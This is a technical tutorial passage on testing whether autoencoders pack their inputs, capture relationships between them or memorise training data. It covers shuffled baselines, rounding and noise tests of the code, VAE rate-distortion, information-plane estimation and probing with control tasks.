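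The same problem arises when randomly held-out examples include near copies of training examples. Suppose a set of pictures shows an object in one of ten positions and at one of ten sizes, with a hundred slightly different pictures of each combination. If the experimenter holds out a tenth of the pictures at random, every combination will almost certainly still appear in the training set, so a network that stored one picture of each combination would do well on the test.

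A stricter test holds out whole combinations of values, such as every picture with the third position and the seventh size. Both values occur in training, but never together. A lookup table has no entry for such a picture, but a network that encodes position and size separately can combine the two.

However, holding out combinations makes position and size dependent in the training data. With one of the hundred combinations missing, the total correlation between them is about 0.013 bits. If the experimenter holds out half of the combinations in a chequerboard pattern, it rises to one bit, because knowing the position now rules out half of the sizes. A network that fails on the missing half may have learned this artificial relationship instead of memorising pictures. It is therefore better to hold out a few combinations at a time and repeat the test with different ones.

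A decoder that is a pretrained language model may have memorised the test texts during its earlier training. The books in Kuratov and colleagues' experiment were publicly available and had probably been in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with fan fiction from after October 2024, which was newer than the models. Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed as many tokens as it had for the books, and the vector supplied only about 2 per cent fewer bits, so memorisation explains little of the result.

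The table shows what each kind of network should do in its pure form.

| Test | Packing | Relationship | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, inputs that break the relationship | Low error | High error | High error |
| New network trained on shuffled data, equal width and precision | Same error as on intact data | Higher error than on intact data | Same low training error, high error on new examples |
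| Held-out examples that obey the relationship | Low error | Low error | High error, unless training included near copies |
| Held-out combinations of independent factors | Low error | Low error if the network encodes the factors separately | High error |

Real networks, such as Zhang and colleagues' denoising autoencoders on uneven data, can mix these behaviours. An average over all held-out examples could therefore hide the memorisation.

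### Choosing what to shuffle

A column that is mostly zeros stays mostly zeros after shuffling, so an autoencoder that saves bits only because its inputs are sparse has the same error on the shuffled data. The equal error shows that the network did not use a relationship between inputs, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network merely packed them.

In the N-bit encoder problem with eight inputs, exactly one input is 1, and the joint entropy is 3 bits. Shuffling each column independently leaves each input equal to 1 an eighth of the time but breaks the rule that only one can be 1. The joint entropy rises to 8 × 0.544, or about 4.35 bits. Of the 5 bits that a code can save compared with plain storage, 3.65 come from the rarity of 1s and remain after shuffling, and the other 1.35 come from the dependence between inputs.

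A test of whether a network uses sparsity has to include a baseline without it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared data generated from mostly inactive hidden features with normally distributed data of the same mean and standard deviation. Their autoencoders needed much less activity in the code to reach a given accuracy on the sparse data than on the normally distributed data.

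The choice of columns also matters. Suppose two independent sparse features a and b have the same variance, but the dataset records a + b and a − b. These columns are uncorrelated but not independent, because they have the same absolute value whenever only one feature is active. Shuffling the columns destroys this dependence. A gap therefore shows a relationship between the recorded inputs, but that relationship may come only from the choice of measurements.

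Shuffling within each example keeps the example's values and changes only their positions. *Supervised and unsupervised learning of (1+1)-dimensional even-offspring branching annihilating random walks* (2023) describes an autoencoder that encodes the positions of particles on a grid into one latent. The experimenters moved the particles in each configuration to random positions and trained the autoencoder on the result. The latent still followed the density of particles, as it had for the original configurations, so the autoencoder had apparently captured the number of particles and not their arrangement. This is still a relationship between inputs, because every position in a dense configuration is more likely to be occupied. Shuffling each column across configurations would have removed that relationship too.

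*Machine learning of (1+1)-dimensional directed percolation based on raw and shuffled configurations* (2023) used only the largest connected cluster of particles as input. Random shuffling breaks up such clusters, and the leading principal component shrank as the proportion of shuffled positions grew.

*Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) argues that permuted data are an inadequate baseline for prediction, because a learning method can sometimes recover the true relationship from them. For example, a method that assumed y rises with x could sort both shuffled columns and match them up again. This objection is weaker for an autoencoder with a shuffled test set, because the recovered rule would give the wrong y for most shuffled pairs.

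Sometimes the relevant baseline changes the source of the data. Sparse autoencoders have a middle layer that is wider than their input, but only a few latents are active at a time. Researchers train them on the internal values of language models, hoping that each latent will stand for a concept the model has learned. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they fed the original models random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

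A large language model then described what activated each of 100 latents per autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted the activations. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random weights. In the smallest models, random weights gave lower scores than trained ones.

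The autoencoders for random models had probably captured a real property of text, namely that most words are rare and each word always enters the network as the same vector. Heap and colleagues show that multiplying sparse data by a random matrix preserves this kind of structure, so it was present even though the random models had not learned it. Trained and random models did differ on a more specific measure. Latents from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas latents from the random models mostly responded to one token or a few.

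Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder itself. One type of sparse autoencoder explained 85 per cent of the variance in a language model's internal values when trained normally, 58 per cent when its decoder was random and frozen, and 79 per cent when its decoder directions had to stay near their random starting points. Those directions could still turn by about 37 degrees, so this last version had learned a good deal.

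They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43 per cent with a similar reconstruction error.

### Anomalies with low error

Engineers have long used a version of the frozen test to find faults and intrusions. They train an autoencoder on normal data and flag any input with a large reconstruction error, assuming that anomalies lack the relationships the network relies on. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that inputs far from all the training data can have almost no error.

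A linear autoencoder provably reconstructs every point in the subspace spanned by its principal directions perfectly, however far away the point is. The line network also returns (1000, 2005) unchanged, although it was designed for x between 0 and 15. This pair obeys y = 2x + 5 like all the others, so the network has not packed it. A low error on a strange input is therefore evidence of packing only if the input breaks the relationship.

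Nonlinear autoencoders can behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the training data, the set of active ReLU units stops changing, so the network becomes linear there. Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder with two latents on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They decoded points from across the latent space, fed the resulting images back in and looked for low reconstruction errors. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. With 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

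The failures occurred in only some runs, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. Some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Detecting a handful of anomalies well is therefore weak evidence that a network will detect others. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such failures directly, using gradient methods where the latent space is too large to scan.

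Normal inputs can also have large errors if the code has the wrong shape. For example, a single latent can't represent a circle without giving some neighbouring points distant codes. Adding a latent fixes this but makes it easier for the network to copy anomalies. Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, avoid this trade-off by building the shape into the code. For data on the surface of a sphere, they use three latents and rescale them so that the code always lies on a sphere. This network reconstructed the whole surface, as did one with three unrestricted latents.

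The unrestricted network could in principle copy any point in space. The spherical code cannot represent a point's distance from the centre, so its network should reconstruct points off the surface with some error. On simulated top-quark decays, codes with a suitable shape separated anomalous events from normal ones better than ordinary codes did.

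## Adding noise to the code and counting its bits

An experimenter can round the latent code or add noise to it, instead of changing the inputs, and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Rounding and noise limit the number of bits the code can carry, which the bottleneck width doesn't do.

A layer's width is a poor guide to how much of its input can be recovered, even in networks not designed for compression. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct the inputs of individual layers in image classifiers from each layer's outputs. Four layers of ResNet50 each turn 1,152 numbers into 128, but a linear decoder recovered 52, 85, 52 and 38 per cent of their inputs' variance. The ratio of the two widths predicted recovery less well than a measure that depends on the data: the number of principal components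 that hold 98 per cent of the input variance, divided by the number of outputs.

### Rounding the code

In the rounding test, the experimenter rounds each latent to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels and decodes the result. Each latent then carries at most b bits. The actual rate is the entropy of the rounded code, which is lower if some levels are rare or unused. For example, the code for the line y = 2x + 5 has a rate of 4 bits even in a latent with room for 32.

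Which outputs the rounding damages also matters. Marron's network packs the inputs 3, 2 and 3 into the number 211. Replacing the last three binary digits with zeros gives 208, which unpacks to 0, 2 and 3, so one input is lost and the other two are still exact. Zeroing the next three digits as well gives 192, which unpacks to 0, 0 and 3. On the line, the point (11, 27) has the code 11, which is 1011 in binary. Zeroing the last two digits gives 8, and the decoder outputs (8, 21), so both coordinates are wrong.

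Even when a code captures a relationship, noise can damage one input more than another on a single example. If the code is an angle on a circle, a small change in the angle changes y much more than x near 0 degrees, and x much more than y near 90 degrees. In Marron's code, however, the same input loses accuracy first on every example.

### How fast the error falls

The total number of bits and the error together show how many independent directions the data have. Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A code with b bits in total has 2ᵇ codewords, so each has to stand for a volume of 2⁻ᵇ on average. If these regions are small cubes, their sides have length 2^(−b/d), and the root-mean-square error is

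error = √(d/12) · 2^(−b/d)

Halving the error therefore takes d more bits, and a plot of the base-2 logarithm of the error against b is a straight line with slope −1/d.

| Total bits | Error, line of length 1 | Error, unit square |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.0011 | 0.026 |
| 12 | 0.00007 | 0.0064 |

The formula does not include the number of latents. In the row code, which sweeps a square with k rows, a single latent with 2ᵇ levels has to cover a curve about k units long, so neighbouring levels are k/2ᵇ apart. The squared error is (k/2ᵇ)²/12 from the rounding plus 1/(12k²) from the spacing of the rows. With k = 2^(b/2) rows, the sum is 2⁻ᵇ/6, the same as for two latents with b/2 bits each. An autoencoder that packs the whole square into one latent still needs two more bits to halve its root-mean-square error, so the slope reveals the packing.

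The best number of rows depends on the number of bits, so this test requires a new autoencoder for each value of b. Rounding the code of one trained network more and more finely gives a different curve. With 100 rows, the first 6.6 bits only identify the row and give almost no information about x, so the total error stays at about 0.3 or more. Each further bit roughly halves the error, as it would for a line, until the error levels off near 0.003 after about 13 bits. Someone who looked only at the middle of this curve would conclude that the data were one-dimensional.

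Kawabata and Dembo (1994), in *The rate-distortion dimension of sets and measures*, proved a general version of the slope rule. Let R(D) be the lowest rate at which any code can reach a mean squared error of D. The rate-distortion dimension is

d = 2 · lim R(D) / log₂(1/D)

as D approaches zero, with the factor 2 because D is a squared error. Kawabata and Dembo showed that this equals the information dimension, which Alfréd Rényi defined in 1959 by rounding the data themselves and measuring how quickly their entropy grows as the steps shrink. One half of the argument is short, and *Arithmetic limiting laws over shifted primes* (2026) gives it in a sentence. Rounding the data down to multiples of h is itself a code, with an error below h and a rate equal to the entropy of the rounded data, so the best code can't need more bits than that. Rezagah, Jalali and colleagues (2016), in *Rate-Distortion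 Dimension of Stochastic Processes*, extended the result to signals that continue over time.

Data can have a low dimension even when the inputs are unrelated. *On the Rate-Distortion Function of Random Vectors and Stationary Sources* (György, Linder and Zeger, 1999) shows that when some inputs are discrete and others continuous, the dimension is the average number of continuous inputs, even if different inputs are continuous in different examples. If each of a thousand independent inputs is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise takes a continuous value, the dimension is 10. The roughly 81 bits that identify the non-zero inputs raise the whole error curve without changing its final slope.

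Shuffling the columns separates the two cases, because it leaves the dimension of the sparse data at 10 but raises that of a line or a circle in the plane from 1 to 2. Comparing the slope with PCA also helps. The information dimension is at most the rank of the covariance matrix, according to slides from Know-Center, an Austrian research company. That rank is the number of latents that PCA, or a linear autoencoder, needs for perfect reconstruction. The dimension equals the rank for normally distributed data. For a circle the rank is 2 and the dimension is 1, so the slope reveals the relationship that PCA misses.

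The theorem concerns the limit of very small errors, and real experiments stop well before that. Data that lie exactly on a curve with 100 rows look two-dimensional until the error falls to about 0.003, after which each extra bit halves it. A straight line blurred by measurement noise looks one-dimensional until the error is smaller than the noise, and then looks two-dimensional. Whole numbers in a fixed range have dimension zero because a finite number of bits removes the error completely. For them, a more useful comparison is the number of bits needed to reach zero error, which is 4 for the sixteen pairs on the line and 8 for the independent pairs.

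### Noise of a known size

Rounding a latent makes training difficult because the rounded value doesn't respond to small changes in the weights, so its gradient is zero. Adding random noise also limits precision but avoids this problem. If a latent is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a small standard deviation σ, the latent carries about log₂(1/(4.13σ)) bits. For σ = 0.001 that is 7.9 bits, and halving σ adds one bit.

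Suppose the data lie on a straight line of length 1 and the latent is the position along it. Noise moves the output by the same distance as the code, so the mean squared error is σ². If the data fill a unit square and the autoencoder uses k rows, the decoder stretches the noise by a factor of k, and the squared error is about

k²σ² + 1/(12k²)

More rows reduce the second term but raise the first. The sum is smallest when k² = 1/(σ√12), where it equals σ/√3. With σ = 0.001, the best number of rows is 17 and the squared error is about 0.00058, compared with 0.000001 for the line. The corresponding root-mean-square errors are 0.024 and 0.001. A network with 100 rows has a root-mean-square error of 0.003 without noise and 0.1 with it.

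When the noise is 100 times smaller, the error on the line is also 100 times smaller, but the best possible error on the square is only 10 times smaller. The slope rule for rounding also applies to noise.

Since the scale of a code is arbitrary, an encoder trained with fixed noise could simply enlarge its code until the noise hardly mattered.

### Variational autoencoders

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) train with noise and penalise this way around it. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every latent. The network draws the latent at random from the normal distribution with those values, and the decoder receives the result. The loss has two terms. The distortion is the reconstruction error, expressed as the average negative log probability that the decoder gives to the true input. The other is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far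 the encoder's distribution is from a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the input. If the reference is the standard normal distribution, each latent contributes

KL = ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A latent with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every input costs nothing and carries nothing. If s is 0.1 and the means vary so that the latent's overall variance is 1, the average cost is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. If the encoder instead kept s at 1 and multiplied the means by about 10, the signal would be equally clear but the average cost would be about 50 nats.

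The example also shows that the KL term can be much larger than the amount of information in the code. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call the KL term the rate, but they prove that it is an upper bound on the mutual information between input and code, which is the rate in the strict sense. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the input. They bound it from both sides:

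data entropy − distortion ≤ mutual information ≤ KL term

The upper bound is exact if the reference distribution matches the overall distribution of the codes, and the lower bound is exact if the decoder's probabilities are correct for each code.

Packing gives a VAE no advantage if it has enough latents. In the example with 17 rows, the single latent used 7.9 bits, but two separate latents with more noise in each can reach the same error on the square with 7.7 bits. A VAE can also leave spare latents unused without raising its loss, so a narrower code does not in itself lower the loss.

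Even a perfect loss doesn't show that the code captured anything. Alemi and colleagues plot distortion against the KL term. The best possible curve starts at what they call the auto-encoding limit, where the code holds all the information and the distortion is zero. It ends at the auto-decoding limit, where the code is empty and the decoder models the data by itself, for instance by predicting each pixel from the previous ones. If the network is flexible enough, both ends and every point on the straight line between them have the same total loss.

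They demonstrated this on data generated from a hidden variable with two values, which occur 70 and 30 per cent of the time. Noise obscured the variable, so each observation contained only 0.5 nats of information about it. A VAE trained in the standard way reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its KL term was 0.0002 nats, so the code held almost no information about the input. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion with a target of 0.5 nats for the KL term. The term reached 0.4999 nats, the model matched the data equally well, and its codes formed two clusters with about 70 and 30 per cent of the probability. The results were essentially the same for dozens of random starts.

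A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term by a constant β. Increasing β favours codes with fewer bits but more distortion, so training with several values gives a curve of distortion against bits. This method would not have worked in the experiment above, because β selects points on the curve by their slope, and all the points on a straight line have the same slope. The same problem can arise in text autoencoders that use a language model as the decoder.

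### When mutual information is infinite

Rounding and adding noise both limit a code's precision. Without such a limit, the number of bits in a code is usually either infinite or a constant. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is infinite for almost all weights if the activation function is tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU (a ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs). This is because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. With a finite dataset of N different inputs, almost any such network gives each input its own code, so the mutual information is log₂ N bits regardless of what the network has learned.

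Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, write that deterministic networks can encode their input "in arbitrarily fine variations" of a layer, even if deeper layers have fewer neurons. This is essentially packing, and it undermined a line of research on classifiers. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby plotted how much information each layer has about the input against how much it has about the correct label, a diagram called the information plane. They reported that networks first fit the labels and then discard information about the input, and linked this compression to good performance on new data.

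Their estimates came from sorting the neurons' values into bins. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with different bin sizes for the same network and its 4,096 possible inputs. With small bins, the estimate approached the true value, which is 8.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 4,096) throughout training. The rise and fall appeared only with larger bins. It reflected how closely the codes for inputs of the same class clustered together, so the compression was a change in the spacing of the codes, with no loss of information about the input.

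Goldfeld and colleagues then made the mutual information meaningful by adding noise to every hidden neuron as part of the network. On handwritten digits, the network made 51 errors with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 50 without it. The mutual information was now finite and again followed the clustering, but estimating it still took many samples. For one of their plots, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, although they found that 4 million gave stable results.

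Geiger (2020) reviewed 20 such studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and found that their results conflicted on whether compression occurs at all. The results depended strongly on bin size or noise level, so those from different estimators weren't comparable. He found the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance on new data more convincing than the evidence for one.

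A dispute about autoencoders had the same cause. *Understanding Autoencoders with Information Theoretic Concepts* (Yu and Príncipe, 2018) reported that layers appeared to lose information about the input late in training once the bottleneck was wide enough, and that the effect grew with its width. Tapia and Estévez objected in *On the Information Plane of Autoencoders* (2020) that an autoencoder with a wide bottleneck can reconstruct its input almost perfectly, which is impossible if it has lost the information. The estimator measures distances between codes relative to a fixed kernel width, so its estimates rise when a layer has more neurons or larger activations. Adjusting the kernel width for both brought the results closer to Tapia and Estévez's theory. That theory assumes that the bottleneck's width limits how much information can pass, which is true only if each latent's precision is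 also limited.

Networks whose neurons can only be 0 or 1 avoid the problem of infinite precision, but the number of samples still limits the estimate. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, calculate that 10,000 samples give reliable estimates for layers of up to about ten neurons. With more neurons, almost every sample has its own pattern, and the estimate levels off at log₂ N, where N is the number of samples. They trained 375 networks and measured only the small layers. Compression was common, but its correlation with accuracy was strongly positive for some combinations of network and dataset and strongly negative for others.

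The same ceiling applies to counting an autoencoder's rounded codes. With 10,000 test images, the count can give at most 13.3 bits, even if the code has ten latents of 4 bits each and can hold 40. Adding up the entropies of the individual latents avoids the ceiling but overstates the rate if the latents depend on each other. The KL term of a VAE is also an upper bound and doesn't require counting codes. Spiridonov and colleagues avoided mutual information and reported the reconstruction error on held-out data instead. In simple cases where they could calculate the true information, the error ranked codes in almost the same order as the true information if the decoder was optimal, and less accurately if it was restricted.

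### Including the decoder

Counting the bits in the code does not detect memorisation, because the decoder can store the images. If an autoencoder memorises 2,000 images and gives each an 11-bit code, the codes take up only 22,000 bits. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the decoder has to hold about 12.5 million bits. The two-part description length, L(H) + L(D|H), includes the decoder's bits as well.

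The difficulty is in measuring the decoder. A million weights of 32 bits each take up 32 million bits, more than the images, but most of those digits may be irrelevant. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe a method called prequential coding that counts what the network learned from the data instead. It records the cost of each example just before the network trains on it, then subtracts the cost of the same example under the final network:

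model bits ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is the i-th example and Pᵢ is the probability the network gives it at that point. The result is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For a VAE, the distortion plus the KL term can be used in place of an example's code length, because the sum is an upper bound on that length.

Suppose a learner sees pairs on the line y = 2x + 5 and at first uses 8 bits for each. If it recognises the line after ten pairs, it uses 4 bits for each later pair. The area above this final level is 10 × 4 = 40 bits, and a thousand pairs take about 4,040 bits in total. If x and y are independent, each pair takes 8 bits from beginning to end, and the area is zero. A network that memorised a thousand such pairs over many passes would still have needed 8 bits for each on first sight. By the end it needs close to zero bits per pair, so the area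 is about 8,000 bits, the size of the whole dataset.

Finzi and colleagues point out that the method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. They also use a stricter method, which trains a student network on synthetic examples from a teacher network and counts only the information needed to select those examples. The stricter method is typically two to ten times slower. The simpler method usually gave estimates several times larger, but ranked datasets similarly.

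They use these methods to estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure in a dataset that an observer with limited computing time can extract. Among all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data, let P* be the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The epiplexity is the length of P*, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable. Uniformly random data have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes their distribution. The line also has little, because its program needs only two coefficients, even though that program saves 4 bits on every pair. Epiplexity therefore measures how much there is to learn, not how many bits are saved by learning it. It also doesn't distinguish relationships between inputs from a complicated distribution within a single input, so it cannot replace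 the shuffled-data baseline.

The time limit matters because some relationships are too hard to find in practice. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its random starting state, which completely determines the result. With rule 15, the models learned quickly, and the epiplexity was low because the pattern is simple. With rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the epiplexity was high. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the results looked like pure noise. An autoencoder trained on pairs of start and result under rule 30 would probably do no better than on shuffled pairs, even though the data contain an exact relationship.

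## Reading the code with probes

Researchers use probes to find out what information a latent code holds, which its size in bits doesn't show. A probe is a small predictor trained to recover a known property of the input from the latents while the autoencoder's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, predicts the property as a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant. Its usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that it explains.

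### A linear probe on packed digits

Marron's packing network turns three inputs into the code c = x₁ + 8x₂ + 64x₃. Suppose the inputs are independent and each takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Each input then has a variance of 1.25, and the code has a variance of 1.25 × (1 + 64 + 4,096). The R² of a linear probe that predicts an input from the code is that input's term in the parentheses divided by the total of all three.

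| Input | R² of a linear probe | Information in the code | Changes as c rises through its 64 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 98.4% | 2 bits | 3 |
| x₂ | 1.5% | 2 bits | 15 |
| x₁ | 0.02% | 2 bits | 63 |

The code determines all three inputs exactly, but a linear probe recovers almost nothing except x₃. This is because x₃ climbs in three steps as c rises (last column), which a straight line can follow fairly well, whereas x₁ changes at every step of c and repeatedly returns to 0.

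For the pairs on the line y = 2x + 5, the code is x itself, and a linear probe recovers both x and y perfectly. The two R² values add up to 200 per cent for a single latent, compared with 100 per cent for the three packed inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the R² values of linear probes on n latents can't add up to more than n × 100 per cent, however complicated the encoder is. A higher total, given enough data, shows that the inputs are correlated.

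A low total shows much less. If the data lie on a circle and the code is the angle, from −180 to 180 degrees, a linear probe explains 61 per cent of the variance of y and none of the variance of x, even though the angle determines both. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the experimenter looked.

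Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the probe into a definition. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and ask how much a code X helps the best of them to predict a property Y:

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log f(Y given X), over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, I_V equals R² times the variance of Y. By this linear measure, the packed code holds 1.23 units of usable information about x₃, close to the maximum of 1.25, and 0.0003 units about x₁.

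Their main example is an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but an eavesdropper without the key can use almost none of it. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although no computation can create mutual information. Marron's decoder does the same on a small scale. Unpacking raises the usable information about x₁ from 0.0003 to 1.25.

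Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. A linear predictor can't recover x₁ from c, but it can compute c exactly from the three inputs. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) recommends also probing in this direction, using an "encoding probe" that predicts the code from known properties. On the packed code, such a probe would fit without error and find the weights 1, 8 and 64, which show where each field begins. On the line, it would fit equally well, but the weights would be ambiguous because x and (y − 5)/2 are equal.

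### Controls for flexible probes

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could learn to unpack the digits, but it could also learn many things that have little to do with how the code is organised. Spiridonov and colleagues note that researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want the simplest possible probe, so that success reflects the code, and others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the code.

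Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring what a probe can learn without linguistic structure. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector, and trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has from its vector. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

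A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. With 10 hidden units, it scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and selectivity rose to 16.6. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank codes differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 per cent to 96.6, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

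Choosing a suitably small probe by hand is awkward. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this by counting the bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the codes. The count also accounts for the probe. One version transmits the probe's weights, each only as precisely as necessary. The other, prequential coding, encodes each block of labels before the probe trains on it. In both versions, the total is small when the regularity linking codes to labels is easy to find.

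| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Bits with weights sent, real / control | Prequential bits, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 kbits | 173 / 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 kbits | 96 / 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 kbits | 115 / 717 kbits |

Sending the tags without using the codes would take about 5,100 kbits. At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the real tags needed far fewer bits. The two versions agree closely, so probes that need few weights and probes that need few examples seem to indicate the same kind of regularity.

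For Marron's code, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the type of probe. Suppose the probe is a step function of c, described by the positions of its steps and its value on each stretch. For x₃, placing three steps among 63 gaps takes about 15 bits, and four values take 2 bits each, for a total of about 23 bits. The total is about 79 bits for x₂ and 128 bits for x₁. A table of random labels for the 64 codes would also take 128 bits, so the calculation with this probe doesn't distinguish x₁ from a control task. A probe that can take the remainder of c after dividing by 8 needs only a few bits for x₁.

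Later work has questioned whether control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) follows the usual reading, that high selectivity means the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, reports that a probe which queries the language model through a prompt scored 74.48 per cent on the control task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that the representation may still be relevant to the control task even though the labels are random. This seems right, since a code that makes word identity easy to read helps a probe learn any labelling of words.

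*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes two reference points instead. The floor is the score a probe can reach from a restricted part of the input, and the ceiling is the score it can reach from the whole input. For the line, a probe given only x can predict y perfectly, so the floor for y equals the ceiling. Finding y in the code therefore doesn't show that the code stores anything about y beyond what x already provides. In Marron's hand-set network for the line, the code can't store anything more about y, because the encoder gives y a weight of zero.

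A probe also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal to remove the property from the representation and measure how the network's behaviour changes. The accuracy of ordinary probes was not correlated with the property's importance to the task. With an autoencoder, the experimenter can intervene directly in the same way, by changing a latent and looking at the output.

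### When a compressed code is unreadable

Whether a code is readable does not determine whether it has captured a relationship or merely packed its inputs, and data compression is a clear example.

Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns a whole sequence into one number between 0 and 1. It divides this range into one interval for each possible first symbol, with widths equal to the symbols' probabilities, then divides the chosen interval in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. If x and y are independent and each has sixteen equally likely values, the method has no relationship to exploit and produces a packed code, in which the first base-16 digit gives x and the second gives y. For the line, y is certain once x is known, so the second step doesn't narrow the interval and the pair takes 4 bits instead of 8.

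When the probabilities are uneven, the borders between intervals no longer line up with those between digits, and they move depending on the earlier symbols. Such codes are very hard to read. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) trained a small language model to predict text byte by byte, used its predictions for arithmetic coding, and trained a second language model on the compressed output. The second model did no better than chance at predicting the next chunk of that output.

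One possible reason for this is that a perfect compressor removes every pattern from its output, leaving nothing to learn. But the result was the same when the compressor used only the overall frequency of each byte, which leaves the patterns of spelling and grammar in place, so the difficulty was mainly in the coding. Models trained only to compress or decompress text in this way also failed after the first few tokens.

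The code became easier to read when the researchers restarted the compressor after every 16 bits, so that each 16-bit chunk could be decoded on its own. The output was still about 5.3 times shorter than the original text, counted in tokens. Models trained on it did better than models trained on raw bytes with the same amount of computation, but worse than models trained on ordinary tokens. The restarts presumably reduced the compression, so in this case models learned better from a code that saved fewer bits.

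Testing whether a code is readable can't replace counting its bits. Arithmetic coding shortens text by using real regularities in language, but a capable model could not read the result. Packing several numbers into the digits of one saves no bits, yet anyone who knows the field widths can read the numbers by hand.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation treats readability as a separate goal from compression. The essay *Condensation* explains it with a set of notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. Condensation minimises the total amount of text fetched to answer particular questions, whereas ordinary compression minimises the length of the whole library.

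For the independent pairs, the two questions are "What is x?" and "What is y?" With a separate 4-bit notebook for each, answering one question requires reading 4 bits and answering both requires 8. The code 100x + y is a single 8-bit notebook with both tags, so even a question about x alone requires reading all 8 bits. For the line, one shared 4-bit notebook answers either question or both, which is the fewest bits possible. By this standard, packing is wasteful and the code for the line is ideal, although both codes use as few bits in total as their data allow.

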